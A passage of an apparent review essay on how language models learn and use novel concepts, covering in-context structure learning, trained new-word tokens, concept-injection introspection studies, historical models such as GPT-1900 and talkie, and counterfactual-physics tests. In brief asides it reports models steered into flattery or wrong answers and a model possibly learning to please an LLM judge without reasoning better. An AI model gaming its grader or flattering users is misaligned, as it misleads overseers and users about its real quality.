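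The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the grid from the Qwen3 models' representations. It could do so about equally well with and without the solved problems in the prompt. But compared with erasing equally large random parts of the representations, erasing the grid hurt the models' answers more when the prompt contained solved problems. So the solved problems led these models to use the grid more, but did not improve the grid itself. An inert representation can therefore become partly usable without any training.

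This does not settle how well current models do on the original task. The researchers told the commercial models to reply with one word and turned reasoning off or to a low setting, so the results mostly exclude the long reasoning models normally do on hard problems. With full reasoning, GPT-6.1-Terra might well manage the task without any solved problems.

Models can also use some representations they form from a prompt. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", each followed by the word it describes, and then a new description to name. Llama-3.1 70B named the right word 88% of the time after 24 examples. The researchers found a set of dimensions in the middle and later layers that organised the concepts, and showed by intervening on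 those dimensions that the model's answers depended on them. But this is an easier test than the grid experiments, because the model already knew what a moon was and the final question was of the same type as the examples. In the grid experiments, the model has to learn new relations between words and then use them to answer a different type of question.

### Teaching a model one new word

In the grid experiments, the model had to work out the new structure from text. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead added a new word to the model's vocabulary. Their method has five steps.

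1. Add a token to the vocabulary and give it an embedding, the vector that a token has before it enters the first layer. The new embedding starts as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. Collect questions that end with a request for an answer of the new kind, such as "Give me a dralk answer." Pair each question with a reply that shows the intended concept and an ordinary reply that does not.
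3. Train the new embedding to make the first kind of reply more probable, and leave every other number in the model as it was.
4. Ask the model what the new word means.
5. Put the model's description into a fresh prompt in place of the word, and measure whether it has the same effect.

The last step, which Hewitt and colleagues call plug-in evaluation, matters because a model can produce a plausible definition of any word. An accurate description should change the model's replies in the same way the word does.

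They tried this on Gemma-3-4B-IT with seven simple concepts, using 2,100 training examples for each. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the model's ordinary replies and the training replies each method closed. A score above 100 means the effect was stronger than in the training replies.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
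| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

The long descriptions were good, even though Gemma had never read a definition of any of these words. One described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". However, Gemma only answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised those answers into the final description. If Gemma's answers about flattery were themselves flattering, Gemini could have detected that and included it in the summary. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like", which Gemma may have used often in its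 answers without mentioning that it was doing so.

The single-word synonyms were much worse. For the word that produced frequent use of "like", Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These have nothing to do with "like", but that word's embedding had started from "single". The synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and its embedding had started from "accurate". The synonyms probably reflected partly the words the embeddings started from, rather than what training had added.

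Other odd synonyms also worked. In an early trial, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though no English speaker would read it as a request to be brief. The same sentence cut the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no part in the training, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a problem for anyone who judges a model's explanation by how sensible it sounds, because a strange answer can correctly describe what affects the model.

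All seven concepts in the table were familiar to Gemma. It could already write short or flattering answers, for example, so the training gave it new names for things it could do. Another trained word came closer to naming an unfamiliar concept. It stood for answers that were more probable under a stronger Gemini model than a reference answer was. English has no word for this property, and examples in the prompt did not convey it well. Only 28% of Gemma's answers had the property after five examples, compared with 67% with the trained word.

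This does not show that Gemma understood what the stronger model would prefer. When asked for this property alone, Gemma gave a short answer 63% of the time, so the word may have worked partly as a request for brevity. Brevity does not fully explain the result, because Gemma gave short answers only 4% of the time when asked for the property together with many numbers. However, its answers then had the property only 24% of the time.

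### Can a model name a concept that researchers inject?

A steering vector acts further inside the network than a new word does. Researchers usually build one from contrasting texts, as Bigelow and colleagues did for their personas. For example, subtracting a model's representations of a control text from those of a text in capitals gives a vector for capital letters. Adding too little of the vector has no noticeable effect, and adding too much garbles the model's output.

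In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, used such vectors to test whether a model can report what is happening inside it. He told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their internal state, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. He injected a vector in only some of the trials. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are now old but were the best of the models tested, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength.

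The yes-or-no part of the question is important. Suppose the vector makes a model more likely to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model will begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love", simply because the vector favours that word. Lindsey does not count this as introspection. Making "love" more likely does not make "yes" more likely, so the model needs some internal sign that its state has changed in order to say that it has noticed something unusual.

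Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state. The model must not simply infer the state from text it has already written. It must also internally represent the fact that it is in that state, beyond being more likely to say a certain word. Lindsey grants that his experiments support this last condition only indirectly.

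Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9% at one layer, and Llama's reached 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in control trials without one. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, with best rates of 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

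When Qwen named a specific concept and got it wrong, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to that concept, one would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the injected word earlier in the conversation. At the layer where this helped Qwen most, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection improved by at most 11.4 percentage points. In a third experiment, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, and correct naming dropped sharply. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. On this view, a model names the concept correctly because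 the vector is steering its answer.

A simpler worry is that injections just make models say yes. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with plain factual questions, but more with questions that resembled the original. At one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. The detection rate exceeded 29% at the layers they relied on, but at many other layers Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in smaller models to a general shift toward "yes".

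Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test in which this shift cannot help. They inject a vector at one of ten positions in the text, or nowhere, and the model has to say which. Models can sometimes find the right position, and the researchers traced this ability to particular attention heads. So at least some detection is more than a habit of agreeing, although locating a vector is different from identifying the concept it represents.

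The strongest evidence that a model can also name the concept comes from *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B detected an injected concept and named it, without claiming to see it in the picture, in 34.7% of trials. It reported an injection in only three of the 972 trials without one. It also named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when the vector alone was steering its answers, which suggests that steering alone does not explain the naming. No other model that could be tested this way showed the same difference. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported 61% of the injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under steering alone.

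*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately but asks whether they represent their own states or merely respond to an irregularity and report it. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to smoke without representing anything about itself. The tests so far do not clearly distinguish between these two possibilities.

A model may also detect an injection internally while its output denies it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 32 billion weights whose answers reported no injection, although its internal representations showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last few layers. When the researchers added to the prompt an accurate explanation of how a model could access its earlier states, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. They could also recover about half of the information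 needed to identify which of nine concepts they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that steering alone might make the injected concept more probable, so the result need not mean that the model recognised it.

A model can therefore represent a concept, act on it, use it for a new purpose or report it without being able to do all four. Gemma's representations can contain a grid that it cannot use to answer a simple question about positions. Gemma can also follow a new word for frequent use of "like" almost perfectly while giving synonyms that don't match the word's meaning, and Qwen can report that something has changed but only guess at what, answering "apple". A model that cannot explain a concept may still be acting on it, and researchers who find a concept inside a model still have to show that the model's answers depend on it.

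## Can a model trained only on old books be led to modern physics?

Researchers invented the grids and the new words in these experiments. They can also make a real scientific idea unfamiliar to a model by training it only on text from before anyone had thought of the idea.

In February 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an experiment like this as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive by itself at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he had asked much the same question, and also whether an AI could have invented the game of Go. *The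 Einstein Test* (2025) had already given that name to a broader test, which would treat a machine's reproducing celebrated human discoveries as a sign of superintelligence.

A model with a 1911 cutoff would have a lot to start from. Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that nobody in a small closed space could tell gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he used this idea to calculate how far the Sun should bend passing starlight. He got half the value that general relativity gives, because in general relativity gravity also curves space. If the training text included that calculation, a model that had reached general relativity would double Einstein's figure, while one that had only learned what was in the text would repeat it.

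### Why a cutoff works better than an instruction

Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much cheaper than training one only on old books, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge has only a causal connection to the question. For example, a model might avoid the word "photon" but still pick from a list the one experiment that later turned out to matter. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) adds that modern patterns of language remain even when a modern model imitates old prose.

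In the Bayesian account of prompting, the instruction can make relativity less probable, but the model can still select it. A cutoff date for the training text keeps relativity out of the weights. If nothing written after that date has slipped in, a correct answer can't come from memory.

Historical models are useful here because they lack later knowledge, not because they are especially good at imitating the past. On the benchmark *Chronologic* (2026), recent reasoning models scored above 90% on filling gaps in texts and on knowledge questions. Talkie, a model trained on pre-1931 text, was only modestly strong even at matching the style of a given decade.

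### How Michael Hla built GPT-1900

GPT-1900 is the most direct attempt so far to lead a historical model to modern physics. Michael Hla described it in an April 2026 essay called *Machina Mirabilis*. The model has 3.3 billion weights, and Hla trained it in four stages.

1. Pre-training on about 22 billion tokens of English text from before 1900, after filtering to remove later material.
2. Further training of the same kind on old physics texts.
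3. Instruction tuning on conversations. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla's notes on one version, lists 32,489 pairs of questions and answers. A modern language model wrote the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning on physics problems. The model produced answers, an LLM judge (a second language model used for grading) scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more probable.

The last two stages expose the model to modern influences. The answers in the third stage may contain modern ways of explaining things, even if they mention no modern facts. In the fourth stage, the judge writes none of the model's text, but its grades still reflect modern knowledge. For example, if a problem offers three assumptions to reject and the model gets low grades for rejecting the first and the second, only rejecting the third can earn a high grade.

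### The prompts and the answers

Hla's prompts describe observations that classical physics could not explain, then list classical assumptions for the model to reconsider.

In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, and light below a certain frequency releases none. This is puzzling if light is a continuous wave, because a strong enough wave should free electrons at any frequency.

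Black-body radiation is the glow of a hot object. Classical physics implied that the object gives off more and more energy at higher frequencies, adding up to an infinite amount, but in experiments the energy falls off at high frequencies. Max Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy only in fixed amounts, and so found a formula that fits the measurements.

In the elevator problem, someone is in a closed elevator far from any planet. If the elevator accelerates upward, objects the passenger drops hit the floor just as they would on Earth.

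In its best answers, GPT-1900 concluded that light carries energy in definite amounts, moved toward a similar idea for black-body radiation, and treated gravity and acceleration as locally equivalent. But the prompts contributed much to these conclusions. If a prompt presents "energy is continuous" as an assumption to reconsider, a model can reach "energy is not continuous" just by adding "not".

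*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that language models can't take this sort of step. On this view, Planck faced a contradiction too large for small corrections, so he had to give up one of the rules he was reasoning with. His idea did not come from generalising over data or deducing consequences. The paper describes a similar argument by Zahavy about general relativity. Zahavy adds that language models lack the physical experience that gives words about forces and motion their meaning.

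GPT-1900 can't settle this dispute. According to the argument, the hard part is recognising that a basic rule must be abandoned, but Hla's prompts collect the contradictory observations and name the candidate rules in advance. A success under these conditions doesn't refute the argument, and a failure could be due to the model's small size.

### Did GPT-1900 understand its answers?

When Hla reworded a prompt or removed its assumptions, GPT-1900 often reached the same conclusion. This is the best evidence that the model had some grasp of the problems, because it rules out the simplest explanation, that the model only negated a sentence in the prompt. But when Hla supplied irrelevant assumptions, most answers went wrong. Someone who understood the observations would have noticed that these assumptions had nothing to do with them.

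Reinforcement learning could explain both results. The model had by then practised on physics contradictions. It may have learned to connect light and metal plates with "definite amounts", however the prompt was worded, and to reject something whenever a prompt contained a list. Reversing the observations, so that brighter light gives each electron more energy, would test this. A model that reasons from the evidence should then keep the wave theory, while one that repeats a trained conclusion would still abandon it.

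Before instruction tuning, the model favoured classical terms over modern ones. Nineteenth-century physicists did the same, so this preference is not in itself a failure, but it suggests that the modern conclusions came more from the prompts and later training than from anything the model had worked out from its books.

One of the conclusions was also not new. Newton had thought that light consists of small particles, which he called corpuscles, and his theory was in the corpus. A prompt about the photoelectric effect could therefore have brought back an old concept, in the same way that a few sentences can make a current model write about phlogiston. Einstein's particles of light differ from Newton's because the energy of each one depends on the light's frequency. The most energy an electron can have when it leaves the metal is

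*K* = *hν* − *W*

where *ν* is the frequency, *h* is Planck's constant and *W* is the energy needed to escape from the metal. Light at the lowest frequency that releases any electrons gives them no energy to spare, so *hν* equals *W* there. At twice that frequency *K* is equal to *W*, and at three times that frequency it is 2*W*. So going from double to triple the threshold frequency doubles the electron's energy. A model that understood the new theory could work this out, but a model that had only revived Newton's corpuscles could not.

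A model can also find the right answer by chance. If it rejects one of three assumptions at random, it will be right a third of the time, and the probability that at least one of ten such answers is right is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. A few impressive answers are therefore weak evidence unless we know how many others the model gave. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's notes on one of the trained versions, advises users to experiment with temperature, which controls how random the output is, to get good results.

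That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation. He saved it when its score peaked during training, which tends to make a score higher than it would be on new problems. The model may also have learned to write answers that the judge grades highly without reasoning better. If answers with phrases such as "definite quantities" get high grades, training will make those phrases more common whether or not the reasoning around them is sound.

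GPT-1900's results in ordinary science give another reason for doubt. Luo and colleagues built a historical model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with several others on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before instruction tuning. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text up to | Weights (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
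|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. Hla's later training on physics may have improved its performance, and modern wording puts historical models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from a common-sense test in older English, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Even so, it would be odd for a model that knows so little school science to understand why classical physics failed.

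Hla sees hints of physical intuition in GPT-1900's answers, but considers them well short of a rediscovery of quantum theory or relativity. He cautions that a model this small may not be capable of the reasoning the problems require. That caveat is reasonable, since GPT-1900 is tiny by current standards and its failures are weak evidence of what a much larger model with the same cutoff could do.

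### When later text gets into the corpus

A cutoff works only if the documents are dated correctly. The sources also differ on what the cutoff was. Hla's essay gives 1900 for the physics texts, but *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the version he then trained with reinforcement learning, gives 1905. Planck presented his solution to the black-body problem in December 1900, so the model's training texts may discuss it. He wrote in German, and English texts of the next few years may not have discussed his idea much. But Hla describes *GPT-1905*, a companion model with a 1905 cutoff, as having learned Planck's early work, though not special relativity or the photon.

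The black-body answers are therefore the least convincing of the three. The other two are safer, because Einstein published his account of the photoelectric effect in 1905 and his first argument about gravity and acceleration in 1907. Hla also trained a version only on physics texts from before 1900, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Giving both versions the same black-body prompts would show how much the extra years contributed.

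Even careful filtering misses some text written after the cutoff. TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both facts to likely sources in long-running publications. The library catalogue recorded the year each series began, so a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* from the 1960s or later could pass as a document from 1789. New introductions and footnotes in old books also let in later information.

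One way to detect contamination is to measure how improbable a description of an event is under the model. The usual unit is bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, divided by the text's length in bytes (roughly its number of characters in plain English). In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 averaged 1.46 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 2.04 on events after it. At those averages, a 50-character description of a later event is about 500 million times less probable than one of an earlier event.

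But *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose surprise at historical events rises gradually from before 1840, rather than jumping at the cutoff. The court chronicles that make up most of its text on the Qing dynasty stop in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. A corpus that ends in a given year usually contains little about the years just before it, since people keep writing about events for decades afterward.

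Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about events. None of the historical models gave a full and correct answer for more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff. This is only weak evidence that GPT-1900's corpus is free of later text, because the model managed just 5.6% for events before its cutoff and would probably also fail to reproduce most of any later facts in the corpus. A test of historical events also can't show whether the corpus contains a stray paragraph on quantum theory.

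### Talkie and the Python test

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a historical model about four times the size of GPT-1900. Talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. The researchers avoided existing chat data and took their first questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They later used Claude models as a judge and as a conversation partner, so talkie has some modern influence. An earlier version wrote in bullet-point lists after this training.

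Talkie's corpus also contains some text from after its cutoff date. The model has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its developers' most interesting experiment, however, used a subject that is much harder to pick up from a few stray documents. They tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991.

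The researchers gave the models several example Python functions in the prompt and asked for a new one. They allowed 100 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. This is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time. The historical models still did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program the historical models wrote was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

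In the best of these, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and was asked to write the function that decodes it. Talkie answered correctly by copying the encoding function and changing the plus sign in front of the 5 to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

This may be too generous. Talkie did need to change the right symbol, which copying alone would not have achieved. But plus and minus are opposites in any arithmetic book, as are "encode" and "decode" in books about ciphers, so the model could have just swapped one familiar opposite for another. A cipher that multiplies would be a better test. If the letters are numbered 0 to 25 and the cipher multiplies each number by 5, starting again from 0 after 25, then multiplying by 21 decodes a letter, because 5 × 21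 is 105, one more than a multiple of 26. Changing the multiplication sign to a division sign would give the wrong answer for most letters, so a model would have to know what an inverse does.

Larger historical models may do better. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one at about the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. *Time Machine Experiments*, from September, still lists talkie among the largest. The quality of old text is a serious obstacle, because all of it has to come from scans of printed pages and the software that reads them makes many mistakes. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on the raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads the pages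 more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

Changing talkie's weights has improved its programming much more than putting examples in a prompt did. A developer trained it on 100,000 records of software work to make *talkie-1930-coder*, which solved 4.48% of the tasks in a version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in software projects. According to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder*, a model of the same design that learned from the web before being trained on software work solved 5.75%. The margins of error are about 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points, so the two models may be equally good. Both scores are low, and after so much practice with code, the models' earlier training may matter little. Still, these tasks are far harder than adding two numbers, and a model that began with nothing later than 1930 could do some of them once its training included enough code.

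## Can current models reason in a world with different physical laws?

Keeping an idea out of a model's training text takes a lot of work, and stray documents still get in. It is easier to test an ordinary model in a counterfactual world, an invented setting whose rules differ from the real ones. Recalled answers are wrong there, so the model has to work out the right ones.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks on this idea. Each task has an ordinary version and one with an altered condition, and the same procedure solves both. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, which has no digit above 8, so each column adds up to nine and carries 1. Other tasks swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, or used a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

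A model could fail these tasks because it ignored the altered condition, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also differs between the two worlds. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. In that base, the number after 28 is 30. A model that knows this but gets the addition wrong has taken in the rule without being able to use it.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and three other models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. They conclude that the models relied partly on narrow procedures that work only under the usual conditions. But people who learned arithmetic in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy can reflect a lack of practice or a lack of understanding. These models are also several generations old.

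### Giving π a new value

Some experiments change only one value or word. In a task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that redefines π as 462, larger models did worse than smaller ones. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes the same pattern in Python code that swaps the names of two built-in functions. Large models tended to choose the continuation that would be correct in ordinary Python. This fits the Bayesian account of prompting, since a larger model may have a stronger prior about what a familiar symbol means.

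*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 15 constants and a range of units, including a minute that lasts 100 seconds. Larger models were more likely to return to the memorised value and less likely to decline to answer. Prompting techniques changed how often models returned to the memorised value but did not eliminate the problem.

Some of their questions have no clear right answer, though, because changing one fact leaves open what else should change. In one, they set the square root of 2 to 5 and asked for the diagonal of a square with sides 5 units long. Using the new value gives 25, but the path between the same corners along two sides is only 10 units long. A model that answers 7.07 may have used the memorised value, or it may have recognised that redefining a number does not change the length of the diagonal.

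Newer models seem to cope better with simple redefinitions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 improved on the π task as it reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stayed about the same. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a model told that "letter" means "mouse" had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. But this is only a renaming, like the "dralk", whereas a new law of physics affects many other things.

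### Three invented worlds

The most detailed test of this kind is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026). It describes in everyday language what an observer would see in three worlds with different physical laws. The descriptions never state the laws, so the model has to work them out.

- **F = mv.** Force produces speed, not acceleration. Pushing a block twice as hard makes it move twice as fast, and it stops the instant the push ends. A stone released from a moving hand drops straight down.
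- **Aristotelian mechanics.** Heavy things fall faster than light ones, smoke rises of its own accord, and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Models have read about this theory many times, nearly always with the comment that it is wrong.
- **Decay World.** Everything an observer measures loses 1% of its value every second, with no friction or escaping heat to explain the loss. The same rate applies to swings, temperatures, spinning tops and orbits.

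Each trial had four stages.

1. Induction: read 10 to 12 observations and propose the smallest set of rules that explains them.
2. Formulation: restate the rules precisely, including where they apply.
3. Prediction: use the restated rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
4. Review: look for errors in the first three answers.

Every stage ran in a new session, and the model received only the final text of its earlier answers. In the first stage, it had to avoid a list of words such as "acceleration", "gravity" and "energy". Even writing "there is no acceleration" counted as a failure. Zhang fixed the prompts and grading criteria before collecting any results, and used a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

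Two LLM judges, Claude and GPT, graded each answer separately. A human settled the disputed cases for any world where the judges disagreed on more than 25% of the answers, which was true of all three worlds.

The condition for passing a trial can be written as a product:

pass = *S*₁ × *S*₂ × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃ × *P*₄ × *P*₅ × *R*

Each factor is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a single failure makes the product zero. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the first two stages, and the five *P*s are the predictions. *R* checks whether the rules form an organised set, with no repetition and with links between rules that depend on each other. Decay World had no such check, and the review stage never counted toward a pass. A model that passed each of the eight checks 90% of the time, independently, would pass 43% of trials.

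Zhang ran five trials per model in each world.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

### Where each model failed

In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got all its rules and predictions right, and failed three trials only because its rules were poorly organised. Without the organisation requirement, nine of the 15 trials in this world would have passed instead of six. The Aristotelian total would have stayed at six, because every trial there met the requirement. Decay World had no such requirement, so it is fairer to compare its zero passes with nine in the F = mv world and six in the Aristotelian world than with six in each.

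Claude found the F = mv rules in every trial, but in two trials it dropped or distorted one when restating them. Gemini failed to find acceptable rules in four trials, and Zhang attributes this to Gemini reverting to the real law, F = ma. That can't be the full explanation, because Gemini still got every prediction right in three of the four. If it had been using F = ma, it would have predicted that a block under a steady push travels four times as far in twice the time, but in this world the block travels only twice as far. Gemini may have missed one of the narrower conditions or used a banned word.

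In the Aristotelian world, Gemini again failed the first stage in four trials and the second stage in the remaining one. Claude failed three trials, making its first error at a different stage in each. GPT-5.5 failed only once, on a prediction.

In Decay World, eight of the 15 trials failed the first stage, four of them because the model did not conclude that a single rate applies to everything. Only three trials passed the first two stages, and all three then failed on predictions. One Gemini trial failed the first two stages but got all five predictions right.

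### What counted as a leak

A leak occurs when a model uses a familiar concept or formula where it should have used the new one. Zhang describes four kinds of leak in the Aristotelian trials.

- Banned ideas in different words. Claude described some bodies as "denser" in one trial and "heavier per equal volume" in another, although density was a banned concept.
- Imported ideas. Claude mentioned bodies speeding up, which none of the observations described, and Gemini wrote that the heavenly bodies move at constant speeds.
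- Exposed knowledge. Claude promised not to give the standard answer that a feather falls just like an iron ball, which showed that it knew this answer.
- Missing ideas. Gemini's rules contained nothing that could keep an arrow in flight, so it predicted that the arrow would immediately fall straight down.

The arrow is a clear mistake, because one of the observations described an arrow flying on for many paces. Some of the other cases are less convincing as mistakes. Aristotle himself argued that the heavens turn at an even speed. Claude's remark about the feather also suggests that it could tell the two theories apart, as someone who understood them should.

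Zhang also counts as a leak Claude's prediction that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air. The expected answer was that such a chamber cannot exist, as Aristotle believed. But none of the 12 observations mentioned empty space. They did include a pebble sinking slowly through honey and falling quickly through air, so it was reasonable to infer that things fall quickly through empty space. A model would be more likely to give the expected answer if it remembered Aristotle's theory, but the test was supposed to make memory useless.

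### One percent of what?

Zhang's most interesting result comes from the 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, four in each trial. The models got 37 right, and in the other 23 they predicted the right direction of change but the wrong amount. In the F = mv world, by contrast, none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with a leaked amount.

According to Zhang, the models most often went wrong by treating energy as the quantity that decays. One of the observations shows the difference this makes. A weight on a spring starts with an amplitude of 10 cm, meaning that it swings 10 cm to either side, and after 100 seconds the amplitude is 3.7 cm. This is what a loss of 1% a second gives:

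10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm

The energy of the spring is proportional to the square of the amplitude. If the energy lost 1% a second, the amplitude would shrink only by a factor of √0.99 each second, or about half a percent:

10 × (√0.99)¹⁰⁰ = 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1 cm

The amplitude falls in both cases, so a model that makes this mistake still predicts the right direction. Getting the direction right in all 60 predictions therefore shows only that the models understood that things run down.

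The total of 0/15 also hides some ability. If each prediction had a 62% chance of being right and errors were independent, all four predictions would be right in about 14% of trials, or about two of the 15. All four were right in one trial.

### Were all the leaks mistakes?

The rule of Decay World cannot apply to every quantity an observer measures. For small swings of a pendulum, the height the weight reaches is proportional to the square of the angle, so if the angle loses 1% a second, the height loses 1.99%. Similarly, as a top spins more slowly, the time it takes to complete a turn gets longer. The rule only makes sense with a list of the quantities it covers.

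The observations provide most of that list for three of the four numerical questions. Those questions are about a pendulum's swing, a cup of tea and a flywheel. The observations give figures for a spring's amplitude, the temperature of sealed water and a top's spin, and in each case the figures work out to a loss of 1% a second. Answers based on decaying energy are hard to defend because they conflict with the figures for the spring and the top.

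In the fourth question, a marble circles a heavy sphere at a distance of 1 metre, and the model has to work out its distance from the sphere after 60 seconds. The expected answer is 0.55 metres, a loss of 1% a second. But the observations describe the radius of such an orbit only as slowly shrinking, without giving a figure. They also describe a freely moving ball as gradually losing speed.

A model could reasonably assume that the marble loses 1% of its speed each second and that gravity works as usual. The marble's angular momentum (mass times speed times radius) would then fall by 1% a second. For a circular orbit under ordinary gravity, the radius is proportional to the square of the angular momentum, so the radius would shrink by about 2% a second and reach 0.30 metres after a minute. This result would count as a wrong ratio under Zhang's criteria, although it follows from the observations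 and ordinary mechanics.

The expected answer also conflicts with the premise that speeds fall in this world. Under ordinary gravity, a marble in a smaller orbit moves faster, so if the radius shrinks by 1% a second, the marble's speed has to grow by about half a percent a second.

Zhang does not report how many of the 23 leaks came from each question. Only 15 predictions were about the orbit, so at least eight leaks came from the other three questions, and those are probably real mistakes.

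Some of the wrong amounts may also come from applying a wrong rule correctly. In the prediction stage, a model works from its own restated rules, and 12 of the 15 trials had already failed an earlier stage. Separate sessions do not prevent this, because the errors are in the text passed from one session to the next. Even if every wrong prediction were counted as correct, the result for Decay World would rise only to 3/15.

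### Small samples, unreliable judges and missed errors

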